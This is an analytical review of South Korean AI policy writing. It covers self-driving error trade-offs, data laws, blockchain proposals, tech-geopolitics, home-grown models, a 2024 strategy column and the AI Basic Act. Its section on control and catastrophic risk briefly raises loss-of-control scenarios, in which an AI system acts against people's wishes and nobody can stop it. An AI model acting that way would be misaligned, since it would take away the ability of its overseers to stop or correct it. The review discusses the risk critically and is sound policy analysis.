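Suppose version A of the software makes mistakes in 1 percent of ordinary situations and 40 percent of edge cases, while version B makes mistakes in 2 percent and 10 percent. The developer prefers the version with the lower weighted error, (1 − w) × ordinary error + w × edge-case error, where w is the weight on edge cases. If w matches how often edge cases occur, say once in 10,000 situations, A has the lower weighted error, but B does once w exceeds about 3 percent. The right weight depends on how much worse a crash is than needless braking, which more data can't determine. By this reasoning, Korean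 carmakers need records of rare events more than extra hours of normal traffic, and they must also decide which mistakes matter most.

The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) puts more emphasis on supply. In its opening speech, President Moon Jae-in promised to make public data open in principle and to expand cloud computing for developers. He also wanted parliament to pass three data bills by the end of that year. They passed in January 2020 and let companies use pseudonymised personal data without consent for purposes such as statistics and research. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, which gives limited protection because a patient's birth date, district and rare disease may be enough to identify them.

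The new rules left questions about personal data in AI unresolved. In July 2024 Korea's privacy regulator issued a guide on using publicly available personal information. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) has examined several bills that would create special personal-data rules for AI development.

The X-event edition contains a similar conflict. Its education chapter recommends AI tutors that adjust to each student's learning history and pace, which requires detailed records on children. The contributors propose mainly technical solutions to such conflicts, such as privacy-protecting technology and blockchain, which they also want to use to check fake news.

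A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep copies of. Each entry has a short code, called a hash, computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, dataₙ). If someone alters an old entry, its hash and all the later ones no longer match the other copies. A blockchain can therefore prove that a broadcaster registered a video on a certain day and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't prove that the video is true. It is also a poor place to store personal data, because nobody can delete an entry. Developers can keep the data elsewhere and put only its hash on the ledger, but then they need another way to keep the data secret.

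### Tech-geopolitics

The Korean word for tech-geopolitics, *gijeonghak* (技政學), replaces "earth" in the word for geopolitics, *jijeonghak* (地政學), with "technology". The 2023 edition applies the idea to what The Asia Business Daily calls a hegemony war led by the United States and China.

The newspaper extracts contain two different arguments for why a technology matters. One is that gene editing matters because states can use food as a weapon. The other, in the chapter on batteries, describes a "Battery of Things", in which almost every device is portable and needs a rechargeable battery, so the market grows quickly. But a large market doesn't automatically give a country power over others, because a threat to stop selling has little force if buyers can choose among many suppliers.

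Seo Yongseok writes in his September 2024 column, *The Era of Gijeonghak*, that Japan uses its strength in materials, parts and equipment as strategic leverage in its alliances. Korea experienced this in 2019, when Japan tightened export controls on three chipmaking materials. The materials cost little compared with the finished chips, but Korean factories had few other suppliers. AI semiconductors also have few suppliers, and Korea has some leverage because its companies make much of the advanced memory that AI processors need.

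In April 2024 the government chose three "game changer" technologies: AI and semiconductors, advanced biotechnology, and quantum technology. The 2023 edition had used the same label for seven technologies, including the first two of these. The overlap is weak evidence that the book influenced the government, since most industrial countries want better chips and medicines. 유 (2024), in *3대 게임체인저 기술(AI-반도체, 첨단바이오, 양자 기술) 확보 전략*, says the aim for chips is high performance with low power use. The ministries' AI-Semiconductor Initiative of 25 April lists nine technical tasks.

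The details of the 2023 edition's "100-year strategy" are unconfirmed. The X-event edition has a fuller argument about how Korea should compete. Its contributors argue that whoever develops a technology first increasingly takes the whole market, so Korea has to lead instead of catching up. They note that more than 90 percent of Korean research projects succeed, which they take as a sign that researchers choose problems that are too easy.

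A simple calculation supports them. A safe project with a 90 percent chance of a gain worth 5 has an expected value of 4.5, while a bold one with a 10 percent chance of a gain worth 100 has an expected value of 10. A state that funds hundreds of projects can take the risk of bold ones, but an individual researcher often can't if one failure ends the funding. The contributors therefore want evaluators to judge results by quality rather than number, and officials to interfere less, since pressure for quick results discourages deep research. This advice is hard to combine with a national list of game changers, because such a list also influences what researchers work on.

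### Home-grown models

It is unconfirmed whether the editions after 2023 propose a Korean language model, but the government has a programme to develop such models. Chang reports that it will invest about 530 billion won by 2027 in Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products. A National AI Strategy Committee, launched under the president in September 2025, directs AI policy across the ministries.

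| 2024 | United States | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notable" AI models developed | 40 | 15 | 1 |
| Private AI investment (billion dollars) | 109.1 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Data centers | 4,049 | 379 | – |
| Share of world AI computing power | about 75% | about 15% | – |

The figures are from Chang, who gives none for Korean data centers. At 1,400 won to the dollar, the model programme is worth about 380 million dollars, roughly a third of one percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2024. This is too little to match the leaders, but it may be enough to maintain a usable alternative in case a foreign supplier withdraws its models.

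Korea is much stronger as a user of AI. Chang cites a central bank study in which 51.8 percent of Korean workers had used generative AI for work, compared with 26.5 percent in the United States. Heavy use raises productivity, but if the models are foreign, it also increases the damage that losing access to them would do.

### Seo's 2024 column

Seo wrote the column a month after a government council approved Korea's first basic plan for national strategic technologies. The plan runs for five years and covers 12 areas divided into 50 fields. Seo, the head of the research center, writes that he co-chaired the advisory committee that helped draw it up. This is the only documented link between the school and Korean policy in this area, and it doesn't show that any particular proposal from the annual reports entered the plan.

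The government will revise the plan every two years, and Seo proposes improvements in the column. He wants more money for basic science that supports several of the 12 areas at once, and a system for finding the technologies that will matter in 30 years. He also wants the government to work out how it would use key technologies in diplomacy, trade and defence once it has them.

The plan already includes measures to train people and to map experts around the world. Seo thinks it needs to do more to keep the people it trains, and warns against losing them to "competing countries". This is difficult because Korea's closest partners also compete for its scientists. An Asia Business Daily headline about top graduates of KAIST and Seoul National University quoted one who would rather earn 500 million in the United States than endure a stipend of 1.5 million won.

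Seo's last proposal is to build partnerships with countries that share Korea's values. He writes that no country can or should be self-sufficient in every technology, so "sovereignty", one of the plan's goals, probably doesn't mean making everything in Korea. He claims that cooperation on ethics, regulation and technical standards is even more important than developing technology together.

The column doesn't argue for this claim at length, but there is a reasonable case for it. If Korea and its partners accept each other's safety tests, a Korean company can test a medical AI system once and sell it in all of those countries. A country that helps write the tests can also make sure its own companies can pass them. Joint development, by contrast, usually benefits only the partners in one project. The case is weaker for a country that lacks something essential, since agreement on ethics won't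 supply a Korean laboratory with processors if an exporter refuses to sell them.

Seo's proposals are also in tension with each other. A country that uses its technology as leverage gives its partners a reason to look for other suppliers, as Korea did after Japan imposed export controls.

### Bias and responsibility

The X-event edition names biased data, AI's lack of ethical judgement and fabricated information as the main harms. It also describes a digitally excluded group, mostly older, poorer or disabled people. Their exclusion contributes to biased data because people who rarely use digital services leave few records, and a system that learns from records will serve them worse. Reducing that bias means collecting more data about vulnerable people, which makes their privacy harder to protect.

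On responsibility, the contributors concentrate on the trolley dilemma, in which a car can't avoid a crash and its software has to choose whom to hit. They think nobody can define a right answer, so society has to agree on an answer and the cars have to follow it. But that agreement wouldn't settle whether the carmaker, the owner or the software company pays afterwards. That question comes up after every serious accident, while true trolley dilemmas are rare. hyobn reports no rule on liability.

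The chapter on work comes closest to discussing the legal standing of machines. Its contributors think that even strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, could not realistically replace people in mental work that carries personal responsibility. This implies that a person should answer for what a machine does. The review does not discuss legal personhood for AI, a duty to explain automated decisions, or military AI, although the edition covers North Korea's nuclear weapons and China's coercive expansion.

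### Control and catastrophic risk

The chapter on self-driving presents "hybrid intelligence", in which people make up for what the software can't yet do, as a route to full autonomy. This reason for involving people disappears as the software improves. Someone worried about losing control of AI would want a person to be able to stop the system even after it drives better than people do.

The edition treats AI as a possible source of disaster. Its first part lists the misuse and dangers of AI among the X-events, together with pandemics and nuclear threats. The review has only a phrase on the subject, and the number of pages on AI in the book is unconfirmed. The review describes no loss-of-control scenario, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can stop it. The extracts from the 2023 edition don't discuss one either, but they are too brief to show that the book leaves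 it out.

The contributors set out a principle that AI systems must not harm or threaten people. They think corporate research and discussion at the United Nations can't guarantee this, because interests conflict and nothing is legally binding. They propose recording ethical rules on a blockchain and building the certified rules into programs so that hackers can't make a system harmful.

This would help only against tampering. An AI model's behaviour comes largely from training, so there is no line of code saying "do not threaten people" that anyone could certify. A ledger could store the hash of an approved model, which would show whether a company is running that model. But the hash would still match if the approved model behaved badly in a situation that nobody had tested.

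### Speed, safeguards and the law

The same book thus contains arguments for both speed and binding rules. These can be compatible if the state interferes less in research and regulates products more strictly. But they can still conflict when a product is ready to launch. In a market where the first company takes everything, a carmaker that waits for social consensus on the trolley dilemma may lose to one that doesn't, and the review offers no solution to this problem.

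Seo's preference for shared norms partly addresses this problem, since a safeguard puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to adopt it too. But he wants to agree on these norms with countries that share Korea's values, which would probably exclude China, one of the two leading powers in the contest.

Moon was more willing to put speed first. His 2019 speech promised a system of "approve first, regulate later" and 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in the 2020 budget, 50 percent more than in 2019. Of the strategy's three main parts, the two on building an AI industry and using AI take up 27 pages, and the one on "people-centered AI" takes up six. Moon promised attention to ethics, but he also linked public confidence to growth: "The more people use AI without fear, the more our industry can grow." Seo later reversed Moon's order of approval before regulation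 by calling for social consensus before physical AI arrives.

The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides some of the legal force that the X-event contributors found missing. Companies must tell users when a product runs on generative AI, and have extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of models trained with very large computing power must assess and reduce the risks. The fines are small, at most 30 million won. No document shows that the annual reports influenced the Act.

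The Act makes companies responsible for managing risks, whereas the blockchain proposal relies on a certified rule inside the program. The Act also exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, an area where rivalry between states gives governments a strong reason to move quickly.
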